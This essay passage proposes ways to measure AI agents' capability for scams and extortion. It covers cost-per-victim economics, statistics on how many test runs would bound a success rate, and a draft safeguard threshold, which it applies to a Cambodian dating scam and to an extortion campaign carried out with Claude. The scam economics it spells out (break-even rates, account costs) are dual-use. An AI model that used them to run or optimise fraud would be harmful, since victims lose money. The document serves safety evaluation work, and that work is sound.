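Suppose a scam has six stages and an agent completes each one 90% of the time. If failures were independent and any failure ended the run, the agent would complete 0.9^6, or about 53%, of its runs. A developer might find that reassuring, since few businesses would accept a tool that fails almost half the time.

But most failures don't end a scam. An agent can open a new account if it loses one, or apologise if it bungles a message. If it gets a second independent try at each stage, it completes each stage 99% of the time and the whole run 94% of the time. Even if it loses the target, it has lost only the time and money spent on that attempt.

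Yield per dollar is a better measure than the completion rate. It is the chance of success per target times the average amount taken per victim, divided by the average cost per target. Suppose one agent succeeds against 53% of its targets at $50 per target, while another succeeds against 5% at $1 per target, and both take $500 from each victim. With $1,000 to spend, the first agent reaches 20 targets and takes about $5,300, while the second reaches 1,000 targets and takes $25,000.

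The cost has to include accounts, or the result will be badly wrong. In the earlier example, a scam yields $2,000 from one approach in a thousand, and the agent costs ten cents per approach. Suppose each account costs $80. If an account lasts for 100 approaches, the total cost is 90 cents per approach, and the scammer takes in $2.22 for every dollar spent. If the platform closes it after ten, the cost rises to $8.10 per approach, and the scammer takes in only 25 cents per dollar. An agent that persuaded twice as many people would raise that to 49 cents, which is still a loss. In this example, keeping accounts open longer would matter far more than anything the Muse Spark test measures.

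### How many runs would show that a model is safe

If an agent fails in every run, its true success rate could still be above zero. With a success rate of p, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%, and that value is roughly 3/n. After 300 runs with no successes, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 runs without a success.

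For fraud, the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% success rate is large. An agent that approached a million people and took $10,000 from each victim would collect $100 million at 1% and $10 million at 0.1%. An agent with a 0.1% success rate would have a 74% chance of no successes in 300 runs. Even in 852 runs, the number of scenarios in Meta's test, that chance would be 43%.

Testers could base the number of runs on the scam's economics. A scammer breaks even when the success rate equals the cost per target divided by the average amount taken per victim. To show that an agent can't make money, testers need an upper limit on its success rate that is below the break-even rate. If no run succeeds, the number of runs needed is about three times the amount taken per victim divided by the cost per target. The scam in the last example, which costs 90 cents per target and takes $2,000 per victim,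 would need nearly 6,700 runs. A slower scam that costs $30 per target and takes $10,000 per victim would need 1,000.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, which simulated runs often aren't. Suppose testers do 100 runs with each of 30 simulated victim personalities, and results for the same personality have a correlation of 0.05. A standard correction divides the total of 3,000 runs by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so they provide about as much information as 500 independent runs. The upper limit is then about 0.6% instead of 0.1%. Using more varied victims would help more than doing extra runs with the same ones. If the simulated victims are all unrealistically stubborn, more runs won't correct the result.

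Small numbers of successes are also hard to interpret. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in one of 20 intrusion attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.1% to 25%.

### A draft threshold

The table sets out a possible threshold for the middle tier, which requires safeguards but no halt. The numbers are starting points, and a developer would need to adjust them after a few trials.

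| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted human steps | People may set the goal, supply money and buy services that are already on sale. Their total work, including supervision, takes no more than a tenth of the hours that a crew without frontier AI would need for the same number of victims |
| Scale | The model can keep up at least 1,000 scam conversations at once for four weeks, or extort at least ten organisations in a month |
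| Cost | Each dollar collected costs no more than half of what it would cost that crew, counting accounts, computing, failed attempts and laundering |
| Evidence that a model has reached it | Repeated complete runs in a closed simulation, or a well-documented real campaign |
| Evidence that a model has not | Enough runs, with refusals removed, to put the upper limit on success below the break-even rate, with simulated victims checked against volunteers |
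| Provisional rule | If a model automates a stage that now limits the crime, in a test or a real campaign, the developer treats it as having reached the threshold until the simulation is complete |

The draft counts hours of human work because a criminal could easily avoid a threshold that applied only when no human steps were involved, for instance by approving one transfer a week. Counting hours also covers a model that makes a few people far more productive without replacing them. The drawback is that someone has to estimate how long the work would take without frontier AI, and scam centres don't publish the hours their staff work. Researchers could probably get a rough figure from former workers and police records.

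The cost condition keeps the threshold from applying to agents that work but make no economic sense. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were cheaper than access to a model, so an agent at those prices might have met the other conditions and failed this one. If prices later fell, the same model could cross the threshold, so a developer would have to recalculate the cost from time to time.

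**Date Bait.** The fake dating agency in Cambodia probably met the condition on scale, since it seems to have defrauded hundreds of people a month and must have talked to many more. It almost certainly failed the condition on human work. If it had 500 victims a month and 40 full-time staff, each working 160 hours a month, it used about 13 hours of work per victim. It would then meet the limit only if a crew without AI needed at least 130 hours or so per victim, which seems too long for this kind of scam.

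The provisional rule wouldn't apply either. The network's receptionist chatbot held conversations on its own, but conversation isn't the stage that most limits these scams. If agents also replaced the operators and mentors, leaving three supervisors, human work would fall to about one hour per victim. That would probably meet the condition on human work, and the result would then depend on the cost of the network's advertisements, accounts and laundering.

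**GTG-2002**, the criminal who used Claude to extort organisations, is much harder to judge against the draft threshold. His campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, which is above the draft's minimum of ten. If one operator worked full time, he spent about nine hours on each. He would meet the limit if a crew without AI needed at least 94 hours per organisation, which is plausible for breaking in, sorting the files, setting a demand and negotiating. But Anthropic didn't publish the operator's hours, and he may have had help.

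Anthropic didn't report whether anyone paid, so the condition on cost can't be checked, and the campaign alone doesn't show that the model had reached the threshold. But the campaign would trigger the provisional rule, because Claude did much of the skilled work that normally limits how many organisations one person can attack. Anthropic would then have had to strengthen its safeguards or run a full simulation, in which the agent attacked mock companies, faced professional negotiators and tried to collect through a mock exchange. Logging the operator's hours in that simulation would also provide the figure missing from the real case.
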